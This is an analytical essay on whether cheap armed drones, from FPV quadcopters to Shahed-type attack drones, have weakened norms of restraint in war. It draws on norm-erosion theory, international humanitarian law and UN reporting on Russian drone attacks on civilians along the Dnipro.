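# What happened to military restraint norms when drones became cheap

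## Cheap drones and the rules on using force

An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. For about fifteen years after the first strikes in 2001, armed drones were large, expensive machines that a few states flew, the United States far more than any other. Since about 2016, insurgents, criminal gangs and mass armies have taken up versions that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Restraint norms are shared expectations, whether or not a treaty states them, that an armed actor will not use force in certain ways or against certain targets. To judge whether those norms held once almost anyone could buy an armed drone, we first need to specify which drones became cheap, because drone prices differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

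### Four classes of armed drone

The standard large armed drone is the MQ-9 Reaper, built by the US company General Atomics. Its crew can watch a target for hours before striking it. Price estimates vary widely. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* gives official and company figures from $13 million to $28 million, most commonly about $16 million. The Air Force's figure in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) is $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. The United States lost at least 45 of its roughly 185 Reapers in its 2026 war with Iran, an expensive loss at either price. The Air Force now wants a successor with a $10 million airframe, not including sensors, as Novelly reported in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (2026). China sells a drone of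 the same class, the CH-4. *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, named Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq among the buyers.

Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 does the same job on a smaller scale for much less money. Péria-Peigné's *TB2 Bayraktar* (2023) put its price at under $5 million and described its performance as unexceptional. The defence publisher Janes lists its endurance as 24 hours. The typical buyer is a state that could never afford a Reaper fleet, or that the United States would not sell one to. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted at least ten African countries that had received Turkish armed drones since the start of 2022. The boom in TB2 sales may already be over. Shephard Media's *Bayraktar TB2* shows spending on the model peaking at $551 million in 2022 and falling to about $225 million in 2026, as more countries choose to develop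 their own drones.

A one-way attack drone is closer to a slow cruise missile than to either of these aircraft, since it crashes into its target and explodes. The best-known model is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran-2. Reed (2026), in *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, gives the usual price range of $20,000 to $50,000. This range is constantly repeated, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* traced the common figures to a few early outside estimates, including one of $80,000 from a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone. It used $35,000 in its own calculations. Phenomenal World (2026) called the usual method of estimating such figures unscientific, but nobody in this debate disputes that the price is in the tens of thousands of dollars.

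Russia makes these drones in bulk. Its plant at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan, was reportedly producing more than 5,500 a month by early 2026, according to CSIS (2026). Newer models have jet engines, and Ukrainian military intelligence puts their output at about 3,000 a month (Euromaidan Press, *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*). The first Gerans flew a preset route to a fixed point. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that by early 2026 many carried cameras and radio links that let an operator watch live video and pick a new target in flight.

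The FPV (first-person-view) drone is the smallest and by far the most common type. A pilot steers it through a live video feed, often straight into a vehicle or a person. The one in Chiu's *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (2026) cost $400. The term "short-range drone" covers both FPV drones and quadcopters that drop a grenade and return for another. Ukraine was on course to make more than a million drones of all kinds in 2024 and claimed a capacity of 4 million for 2025. In July 2026 President Zelensky gave a figure of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). A wartime president has reasons to inflate the figure, but a separate Ukrainian estimate from November, in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, is 8 to 9 million for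 FPV drones alone.

| Class | Price of one | Reach | Load | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper type | $13–50 million | More than 24 hours aloft, under satellite control | Hellfire missiles and guided bombs | Rich states |
| Bayraktar TB2 type | Under $5 million | 150 km | 55 kg | Middle-income and poorer states |
| One-way attack drone | $20,000–80,000 | 1,000–2,500 km | 40–90 kg warhead | Russia, Iran and groups that Iran arms |
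| FPV drone | Hundreds of dollars | Around 10 km or more | A small explosive charge | Mass armies, insurgents, criminals |

### What became cheap, and why

A Reaper can circle over a house for a day, follow a car that leaves it, fire, and return to base, whereas an FPV drone flies once, for minutes. The Reaper has not become cheaper, and General Atomics' newer version costs roughly $30 million. The magazine Reason argued in October 2026 that treating the two alike obscures what changed, since the early drones were useful only to someone with the resources for mass surveillance, while the new ones amount to a poor man's air force.

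Drones therefore lowered the price of certain attacks. The older tool for destroying a tank a few kilometres away is a guided missile such as the American Javelin. Davis (2025) calculated in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the cost of one Javelin, and that the drones fly over four times as far. Even if only one drone in ten hits, the same money buys 13 hits, compared with at most one from the missile. This is better evidence than the story of the $400 drone and the $19 million helicopter, which leaves out all the drones that missed. For hitting a building hundreds of kilometres away, the older tool is a cruise missile, and a Shahed drone costs a fraction as much, according to the think tank CFR.

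The Shahed is also the one clear case of a single drone model whose price fell. Russia paid Iran over $370,000 apiece in 2022, or about $193,000 each on an order of 6,000, according to leaked documents summarised by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Russia now makes its own for about $70,000 each, by a Ukrainian intelligence estimate. Part of that drop presumably comes from no longer paying Iran's mark-up, so it overstates how much manufacturing costs fell.

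Most public argument about drones before 2016 centred on the practice of watching a suspect for weeks and then killing him from another continent. That practice stayed expensive. If cheap drones weakened any norms, the effect should appear where cheap attacks happen, near front lines and against fixed targets far behind them.

Small drones became cheap because other industries had already paid to develop their parts. According to Davis, a satellite-navigation receiver today costs 0.13 percent as much as the US Army's portable set of 1980 and weighs 0.029 percent as much. A smartphone can hold more than 25 sensors, each adding little to its price, and thermal cameras that were once military equipment are now sold in hardware stores. Chinese companies, especially DJI, combined such parts into consumer quadcopters and sold them worldwide. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and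 Bartos, 2025) puts the average price of a commercial drone at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and lists the Ukrainian military and the Islamic State among those that have armed them.

The last step, assembly, needs very little. Schwartz and colleagues describe an engineer with a rebel force in Myanmar who builds drones in a cave, using a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial drones and advice from online chat rooms. At the other end of the scale, Davis cites one Ukrainian firm that makes more than 30,000 drones a month, at a time when the United States was making 50,000 standard 155mm artillery shells. Even the Geran, a much bigger weapon, has flown with a Raspberry Pi hobby computer and modems from the Chinese company ZTE. These parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and most buyers want them for civilian purposes.

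### From the Predator to mass use

The United States sent the Predator, the Reaper's smaller forerunner, to Bosnia in 1995 as an unarmed spy plane. It tested the aircraft with Hellfire missiles in early 2001 and rushed the missiles to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11. CNAS dates the first strike to November 2001, while Krähenmann and Dvaladze, in *Humanitarian Concerns raised by the Use of Armed Drones*, date it to October. In November 2002, a CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda member in Yemen in the first known drone strike away from a battlefield. From 2009 to 2018, according to Schwartz and colleagues, US operations caused the vast majority of deaths from drone strikes worldwide. By 2021, the US share had fallen to 16 percent.

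Other states had been buying or building their own. CNAS counted at least 16 countries with armed drones in 2017, and in 2020 Azerbaijan used TB2s to destroy about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Around 2016 Islamic State fighters in Iraq began arming shop-bought quadcopters, and during the battle for Mosul they dropped grenades from them onto Iraqi soldiers. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, used Shahed-type drones against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

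Every class of cheap drone has been used in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's army had TB2s from the start of the full-scale invasion. Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on September 13. Short-range drones were improvised at first but then grew into an industry, and Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Davis cites one report that FPV drones now account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

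Drone use spread much faster among non-state groups than among states. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, analysed figures from ACLED, an organisation that logs violent events around the world. Sixteen states used drones in 2018, and 40 did in 2023. Over the same five years, the count of non-state groups that had ever attacked with a drone went from six to 91. Recorded strikes rose from 421 to 4,957, but deaths grew more slowly, by 168 percent to a little over 3,000. Deaths per strike therefore fell from about 2.7 to 0.6, as one would expect when small munitions replace missiles.

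The strike figures are surely too low for Ukraine, though. They include about 1,500 strikes from that war in 2023, roughly 30 percent of the year's total, but by some estimates Ukraine alone was losing 10,000 drones a month, many of them unarmed scouts.

A newer count, in ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), found that 469 non-state groups had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. This is a running total, so comparing it with the 91 would exaggerate the growth. Adoption within one country can still be very fast. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reported that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The Colombian defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. But most groups that have tried drones use them little. *How Often Overlooked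 Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups happen in the Middle East and North Africa.

### The law that already applied

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight a war, whatever their reasons. Most of it is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977, and customary law, which binds states and armed groups whether or not they have signed a treaty. No treaty bans armed drones as such, so a drone attack has to meet the same legal tests as an attack with a shell or a bomb.

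Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and must aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian.

Proportionality covers civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected before the strike, so the death toll alone does not determine whether the strike was lawful.

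Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to put the other two rules into practice. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the equipment. An FPV pilot who sees the target on a screen until the last second can check far more than a gunner firing at a map coordinate, and so has less excuse for a mistake.

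Fighters who surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to fight, are no longer lawful targets as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The parties to a conflict must collect and care for the wounded, and medics, ambulances and hospitals are also protected. Surrendering to a drone is awkward in practice because it cannot take a prisoner or carry a stretcher, but the law makes no exception for this.

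These rules bind every party to an armed conflict, including organised armed groups, and individuals who seriously violate them can be tried for war crimes. They do not apply to everyone who owns an armed drone, because violence between a government and an armed group, or between two such groups, counts as an armed conflict only if it is intense enough and the groups are organised enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in *The use of armed drones must comply with laws* (2013) that outside armed conflict, national law and human rights law govern the use of drones, with the stricter standards that apply to policing. Governments do not always classify violence honestly. The ICRC has observed that states have sometimes denied that humanitarian law applied to what looked like a war, and at other times stretched it to situations that did not fit. Whether violence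 involving a drug cartel counts as an armed conflict is debatable, but a killing by cartel drone is a crime under national law either way.

Export controls apply earlier, at the point of sale. A government requires sellers to get a licence before they send listed weapons, parts or know-how abroad, and it can refuse. Governments sometimes agree on common lists, but each enforces them under its own law. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement dating from 1987, share such a list for missiles and large drones.

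## What counts as a norm eroding, and how a lower price could erode one

Humanitarian law and the MTCR both predate cheap drones and remain in force, but the people who launch drones may not feel bound by them. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1990s about how norms become established, and more recently about how to tell when one is eroding.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so researchers look for evidence in what people say. Someone who breaks a norm meets disapproval and usually offers an explanation. For example, the US government showed that it recognised a growing norm against land mines when it explained why it had to keep using them in South Korea.

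The rule that armies spare medics and the wounded goes back to Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who campaigned for the first Geneva Convention after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, campaigners like Dunant win over governments one at a time until roughly a third of all states have accepted the norm. The rest then tend to follow quickly, partly to avoid looking bad, and eventually people stop debating the rule. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty countries, then reached some 48 more in the next twenty. Some governments matter more than others. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 counted for more than that of a country with no mines to give up.

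Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that a norm is stable while compliance stays fairly high and the actors it applies to still describe breaches as breaches. It is eroding when breaches become widespread and those actors stop describing them that way. Norm erosion is therefore a lasting loss of a norm's influence, and its signs are that breaches become common, are neither hidden nor punished, and are openly defended. The loss has to be lasting because armies under pressure in wartime do things that they later disown.

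### What erosion is not

A norm can survive a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that when the United States broke the ban on torture, the ban might have come out stronger if Washington pleaded a special exemption or other governments condemned the violation. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) later found that the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread. But after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president in 2009, African governments' objections to the duty to prosecute such leaders spread across the continent and hardened. The paper's explanation is that the UN's torture committee left room for argument, while the court and the Security Council did not respond to their critics.

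Scholars have been too quick to declare norms dead. *Why norms rarely die* lists norms that various authors have described as dead or dying, including the bans on torture, mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and the use of force. The claim about torture dates from 2009, and evidence from Lesch and colleagues indicates that it was premature.

Sometimes there was no norm to erode. Many proposed norms never win enough support to spread, and no treaty or settled custom ever prohibited armies from using cheap armed drones, so even a million FPV flights against tanks would not break one. During Obama's presidency, the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare* criticized the lack of a normative framework for using drones on the battlefield. If that was right, wide use of drones could not have eroded such a framework, though it could still have eroded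 the older rules on whom an attacker may kill.

A norm may also exist without a particular actor ever having accepted it. Humanitarian law binds organised armed groups whether or not they agree to it, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann trace a norm's social force mainly to acceptance by the people it addresses, and only secondarily to enforcement. If a gang never accepted any limit on killing bystanders, buying drones cannot reduce its respect for that limit. But the share of the world's violence that such gangs commit can change. If it grows, the norm governs less of the violence, even though everyone who once respected it still does.

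Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to separate from erosion. Treaty drafters cannot foresee every situation, so people constantly argue about what a rule requires in a new one. They may disagree about whether a soldier who drops his rifle and waves at a drone is surrendering, but both sides take for granted that surrendering soldiers are protected. Someone who calls the protection itself obsolete is attacking the norm's validity, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect only this kind of argument to weaken a norm over time. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) examined the distinction in six cases, including privateering, the slave trade and whaling. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to survive disputes over application as long as those disputes did not become permanent.

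Großklaus, who studied how governments recast assassination as "targeted killing", thinks scholars of norm erosion focus too narrowly on single norms and give too much weight to sudden shocks. The rule against assassination was tied to larger ideas about sovereignty and liberal government, and people could invoke those ideas to reshape the rule gradually. The objection applies to the claim that restraint collapsed when cheap drones arrived, because that claim attributes the change to one shock.

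Looking at related norms together gives a partial answer. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) compared the norm of nuclear disarmament, which is part of a regime of non-proliferation rules, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no such regime. It concluded that surrounding structures can protect a norm when it is challenged. Distinction, proportionality and the protection of the wounded share the same treaties, so they should be sturdier than the assassination rule was. The direction of reinterpretation also matters. Lesch and colleagues warn that a dispute over how to apply a norm can conceal a deeper attack on it. Whatever interpreters call the process, the rule protects fewer people if every new reading of "military target" includes more civilians.

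### Four tests

There is no agreed measure of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reviews several measures, including legal standing, compliance, implementation and the extent of agreement, and reports that scholars have often reached competing conclusions. For drones, four questions cover most of these measures.

| Test | Answer if the norm is holding | Answer if it is eroding |
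|---|---|---|
| How often do attackers break the rule? | In a small or steady share of attacks | In a large and growing share |
| Do they hide the breach or defend it? | They deny it or call it a mistake | They admit it and call it acceptable |
| How do others react? | With condemnation, sanctions or trials | With indifference or imitation |
| Does official doctrine change? | Manuals and orders keep the rule | New orders permit what old ones forbade |

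How often a norm is broken does not by itself show whether it is eroding. Finnemore and Sikkink keep a norm's strength separate from behaviour because they want to use norms to explain behaviour, and people do break rules they believe in. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count compliance as part of a norm's stability, which is also reasonable, since otherwise a norm that people only claimed to support would count as strong. Breaking a norm can also be a way to contest it. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, found that challengers do this when the norm is not embedded in a system of international negotiation. Most armed groups are in a similar position, because they have no seat at the conferences where governments revise the laws of war.

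Hiding a breach is usually a good sign for the norm, but not always. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* examines the trade in hired combat services, which has grown since 2013 despite a norm against mercenaries. Once someone had broken the rule, it suited everyone, even those who had obeyed it, to keep up a façade of compliance. Open defiance can make a norm look weaker than it is. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that governments that reject a norm nearly always explain why, and in doing so confirm that it exists. So the content of a defence matters more than its volume. An officer who says "that school was a barracks" accepts the rule and disputes a fact, while one who says "anyone still living there is fair game" has discarded the rule.

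Reactions to a breach are probably the best evidence of whether a norm is eroding, because a norm is a shared expectation and reactions show whether others still share it. Written rules help governments punish breaches together, as they did when they sanctioned Iraq over chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, summarizing earlier work by Panke and Petersohn, report that the pair regard unpunished breaches as the trigger for erosion. But governments often don't condemn an ally for what they would condemn in an enemy, so silence from the violator's allies is weaker evidence of erosion than silence from everyone.

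Doctrine changes slowly, so an unchanged text is weak evidence that a norm has held. A US executive order had banned assassination long before American drones began killing named suspects. A changed text is much stronger evidence that a norm has eroded. This test hardly works for groups that publish no doctrine, though a commander's orders or a training video can substitute.

The four answers do not add up to a score. If breaches are frequent but the attackers deny them and other governments punish them, that suggests a norm under strain. A finding of erosion also requires years of either open defence of the breaches or broad indifference to them.

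### The argument from price

People who blame cheap drones for a loss of restraint rarely set out the steps of the argument. They are roughly these:

1. A lower price adds users.
2. Each user makes more attacks.
3. Each attack carries a lower political cost.
4. Attackers become harder to identify and punish.
5. Breaches therefore multiply and go unanswered, until the norm loses its hold.

The claim about users has the most evidence. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How one-way attack drones challenge security norms in Ukraine* (2023) describes volunteers building drones in basements with donated money. One Russian group estimated that a drone able to carry three kilograms for seven to nine kilometres should cost no more than $442. The best objection is that money was never the only barrier. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist cited in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues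 that armed forces also need the organisational capacity to absorb a new weapon, including changes to training and doctrine. The journal article supposed that most terrorist groups lacked the capacity to operate drones. But ACLED counts hundreds of non-state groups using drones, which shows that this barrier has largely fallen too for small drones, though most of these groups use them little.

The objection is stronger for larger drones. The Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, reports that Turkey sells armed drones to African governments quickly and without human rights conditions, and that Iran and China sell on similar terms. Lower prices helped Turkey make these sales, but so did its willingness to sell to governments that other suppliers would have questioned. A rich state could have sold expensive drones on the same terms by offering generous credit.

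Each user seems likely to attack more often when an attack costs a few hundred dollars, but showing this requires evidence about attacks by all weapons, not just drones. Drone use alone can be heavy. Islamic State made between 60 and 100 attacks a month with converted quadcopters in Syria between 2015 and 2017, according to the Ploughshares Monitor, and the United Arab Emirates detected more than a thousand Iranian drones in the first week of March 2026. Some drone attacks, however, replace attacks with other weapons. The Egmont Institute observes that the armies in Ukraine use up drones at the rate of artillery shells, and an army that sends a drone where it would otherwise have fired a shell has not made an extra attack.

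Substitution also leads to the most hopeful objection to the argument, that cheap precision could spare civilians. An FPV pilot can check a target far better than a gunner can, and can steer away at the last moment. An army that replaced most of its shells with such drones could make the same number of attacks and kill fewer bystanders. Poor armies can afford these drones, whereas until recently only rich states could buy such accuracy in quantity.

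The Egmont Institute rejects the idea that cheap drones are being used for precise strikes. It describes the drones in Ukraine as disposable munitions fired in bulk, and says Iran's strategy in its Gulf campaign was volume, not precision. The claims about precision and volume rest on different weapons. Iran's Shaheds are one-way attack drones, which the Ploughshares Monitor rates as less accurate than conventional missiles. FPV drones are precise, but that helps a pilot hit whatever target he chooses, including a civilian. UN monitors found that short-range drones became the deadliest weapon for civilians near the front in Ukraine. The precision objection is therefore right about what the technology allows, but it fails as a prediction wherever attackers do not want to spare civilians.

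The idea that drones make force politically easier to use is older than cheap drones. Governments that fight with drones, proxies and partner forces avoid the "body bags" that turn voters against a war, and the Egmont Institute thinks this still attracts states to drones. But the expensive Predator already kept its crew out of danger in 2001, because the protection came from removing the pilot, not from a lower price. Lower prices extended that protection to governments and groups that could not afford a Predator, and made losing an aircraft trivial. In a war like Ukraine's, where both armies suffer heavy casualties anyway, drones seem unlikely to make the decision to fight much easier. The institute asserts the effect on governments' decisions without measuring it, so the premise is plausible for raids and interventions but weak for full-scale war.

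Cheap drones may make it harder to identify some attackers but not others. Thousands of people can build the same weapon from the same Chinese parts, but the drones also leave a great deal of evidence. Pilots in Ukraine film their attacks and their units post the footage online, so a unit that wants credit for its kills is easy to identify. The Ploughshares Monitor also describes AeroScope, a tracking system that DJI made for police, which picks up the position of most DJI drones and of the people flying them. Ukrainian officials complained that Russia was using it to find and target their operators. A criminal gang that builds its own drones and posts nothing is harder to identify.

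An attacker may go unpunished even when it is identified. In January 2022 a Turkish-made drone of the Ethiopian air force bombed a school compound in Dedebit, in the Tigray region, where displaced people were sleeping in tents. It killed at least 57 civilians. The Egmont Institute also cites ACLED's figure of at least 669 people killed in more than 70 drone strikes in the Amhara region since 2023. Ethiopia's army chief gave the head of Baykar, the Turkish manufacturer, a national honour, and Turkey's NATO partners offered no serious rebuke. The institute attributes the West's reticence largely to Ethiopia's value as a regional stabiliser. The result on the four tests is mixed, because the army denies targeting civilians but the West said little, even though the attacker was known.

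A better version of the fourth premise concerns the size of attacks. The average drone strike now kills far fewer people than it did when most armed drones were large. A bomb that kills fifty people attracts journalists and perhaps a UN inquiry, but fifty grenades that each kill one person, spread across a province over a year, may attract neither, even if everyone knows who dropped them.

In the last step of the argument, unanswered breaches can weaken a norm in two ways. An attacker who sees others escape punishment expects to escape it too. And many people obey a rule only if their opponents do, so each side's breaches give the other a reason to stop obeying. But conspicuous cruelty can also strengthen a norm by provoking people to defend it. Dunant, for example, began his campaign after seeing a battlefield full of wounded men. The effect of breaches on a norm therefore depends on how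 people respond to them, and not only on the price of the weapon.

### Ten times the violations at the same rate

Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks in a year with shells and missiles, and 50 of them are unlawful. It then buys cheap drones. The next year it makes 10,000 attacks of similar size, and 500 of them are unlawful. The number of unlawful attacks rises tenfold, but their share of all attacks stays at 5 percent.

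If the average unlawful attack does as much harm as before, unlawful attacks kill or injure ten times as many civilians in the second year. A government deciding whether to restrict drone sales has good reason to care only about that number. The army's soldiers, however, are no more willing to break the law than they were a year earlier, and the norm influences each decision about whether to attack as much as it did then. A headline about a tenfold rise in war crimes would be accurate, but the rise would not be evidence that the norm had eroded.

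The norm could still erode later because of the rise. Suppose the army's prosecutors can handle 25 cases a year. In the first year they try half of all unlawful attacks, and in the second year one in twenty. Nobody has become more lenient, but a soldier who breaks the law now has a 95 percent chance of avoiding trial. If soldiers notice, the rate may start to climb in the third year. This is the most convincing route from a low price to a weaker norm, since nobody's attitude has to change at the start. Hiring more prosecutors would then be a possible remedy, as an alternative to making drones expensive again.

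Outsiders' reactions may not keep pace with the number of attacks either. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) note in *Why norms are categorical* that many norms depend on the category of an act, not its quantity. The norm against chemical weapons calls for sanctions on a ruler who uses them, however many civilians die. A drone attack doesn't fall into a forbidden category, so outsiders have to judge each one by its target and circumstances, which is hard to do for 500 attacks.

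The number of violations can also rise while the rate falls. If the drones' precision cut the share of unlawful attacks to 2 percent, the army would commit 200 violations in its 10,000 attacks, four times as many as before, even though its soldiers had become more careful or better equipped to take care. Or suppose the army never buys drones and carries on as in the first year, while a new militia buys them and makes 1,000 attacks, half of them unlawful. The combined rate rises from 5 percent to 27.5 percent, although the army behaves as before and the militia never respected the norm. Researchers have to follow the same actors over time to find out whether a norm has eroded.

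Real data seldom allow this. Investigators look for dead civilians, and hardly anyone records a lawful attack that destroys an empty truck. If monitors in the invented war logged all 500 unlawful attacks but only 2,000 of the 10,000 total attacks, the unlawful share would appear to be 25 percent instead of 5. Counting civilian deaths instead is also imperfect, because a lawful strike can kill civilians and an unlawful one can miss. Changes over time in the recorded share of attacks that hit civilians are more reliable than the share itself, as long as the monitors' methods and access to the area have stayed the same.

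## Attacks on civilians with short-range drones in Ukraine and Sudan

The record in Ukraine is nearly consistent enough for such a comparison. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine has counted civilian casualties since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it sorts them by the weapon that caused them. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which has a mandate from the UN Human Rights Council, investigates which crimes took place and who committed them.

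### Drone attacks along the Dnipro

In November 2022 Russian troops withdrew from Kherson city across the Dnipro, and the river became the front line in southern Ukraine. In July 2024 Russian pilots on the left bank began a sustained campaign of short-range drone attacks on civilians on the Ukrainian-held right bank. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) concluded the following May that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and that the attacks were meant mainly to spread terror. By then the attacks had hit Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank. They had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds more, according to official sources cited by UN Geneva (2025).

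For that first report, the Commission studied more than 300 videos and 600 Telegram posts and interviewed 91 people, according to the Kyiv Independent. For its second, in October 2025, it interviewed 226 people and examined about 500 videos. Investigators confirmed where 247 of the videos were filmed, according to UN News (2025). This check guards against using footage from other places or wars. Videos can show how an attack unfolded, but investigators usually need a relative or neighbour to identify the victim.

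By October the Commission had found the same method in use along more than 300 kilometres of the right bank, in three provinces. *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2025) describes drones used in sequence, where one breaks a hole in a roof and the next drops an explosive through it. Some drones carried flammable substances. Local authorities counted more than 200 dead and about 2,000 injured over the year, according to Particle News's summary of the report.

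Murder is a crime against humanity when the killer acts as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in pursuit of a state or organisational policy. The length of the campaign and the area it covered made it widespread. The Commission inferred the policy because the units answered to one central command, used the same method against the same kinds of target, and needed a continuing supply of drones and munitions. It identified individual perpetrators, drone units and commanders, all in Russia's Dnepr Group of Forces.

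Forcible transfer means driving people out of a place where they lawfully live, and it does not require physically removing them. Russian drones struck ambulances and fire engines on their way to victims. Shops closed and buses stopped running. A woman who left Antonivka, a settlement beside Kherson city, told the Commission that a few drones a day had become three to five an hour. Telegram channels close to the drone units urged residents to leave, and thousands did. In September 2025 the Commission said only that this might amount to forcible transfer. A month later it concluded that it did, so in its view the attacks were partly meant to empty the riverbank.

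A commission of inquiry cannot convict anyone. Russia did not answer its questions, and denies intentionally targeting civilians.

### Casualties from 2024 to 2026

Short-range drones caused very few civilian casualties in 2022. The number grew gradually, doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from United Nations in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The short-range drone figures for January to June 2026 come from Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks*, which took them from a Reuters report of UN data. The other 2026 figures come from UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026).

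| Period | Civilians killed, all weapons | Injured, all weapons | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Drones' share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 226 | 1,528 | 16% |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 12,142 | 577 | 3,288 | 26% |
| January–June 2026 | 1,396 | 7,978 | 418 | 2,437 | 30% |
| October 2026 | 372 | 1,981 | 68 | 380 | 19% |

Total casualties rose by 3,430 between 2024 and 2025, and short-range drones accounted for about three-fifths of that rise. Casualties from all other weapons combined rose by only 14 percent.

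Short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians and injured 710 in July 2026, the highest monthly toll recorded up to that point, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. By October the toll had dropped to 448 killed and injured, close to the monthly average for the first half of the year and well above the 2025 average of 322. The drones' share of civilian casualties fell to 19 percent because other weapons were hurting many more people than in the spring.

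These counts include only casualties that the monitors could verify, so the true numbers are higher. They also can't show whether Russian pilots became more willing to attack civilians, because that would require a count of all Russian drone flights, and both armies were acquiring drones very fast. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that the drones' range also grew, from around 10 kilometres behind the front line to around 30. That exposed more towns to pilots who may have been just as ruthless before. Evacuation biases the counts in the opposite direction, because many residents have left the front line and a steady number of casualties there means a growing danger for each person who stayed.

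### What the pilot could see

The monitors' best evidence about intent comes from individual attacks. *Deadly Drones* covers 3,030 casualties of short-range drones up to the end of April 2025. At least 237 of the attacks that caused them killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses, and at least 29 hit ambulances or first responders. In Kherson, pilots followed buses along their regular routes and dropped munitions through the roof ventilation window. A 68-year-old man driving home from buying vegetables noticed a drone behind his car, stopped and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The pilot dropped a shell on him, but he survived. Another man, already wounded, played dead so that the pilot would not drop a second munition.

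Failing to verify a target breaches a pilot's duty of precaution, but deliberately attacking a civilian is a war crime. The monitors concluded that pilots had at least failed to distinguish civilians or to take enough care, and that in some cases they appeared to have attacked civilians on purpose. The Commission went further, finding that the circumstances of the attacks in all three provinces showed an intention to kill, partly because pilots had pursued victims, sometimes over long distances.

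Men made up about two-thirds of short-range drone casualties, compared with 50 to 55 percent of casualties from other weapons in Kherson region. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone pilot can single out men. The monitors suggest that pilots may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers. Men may also spend more time outdoors or driving, where drones hit people. Neither explanation accounts for the women, who were a third of the casualties, or for the fact that people over 60 were 34 percent of casualties but 25 percent of the population.

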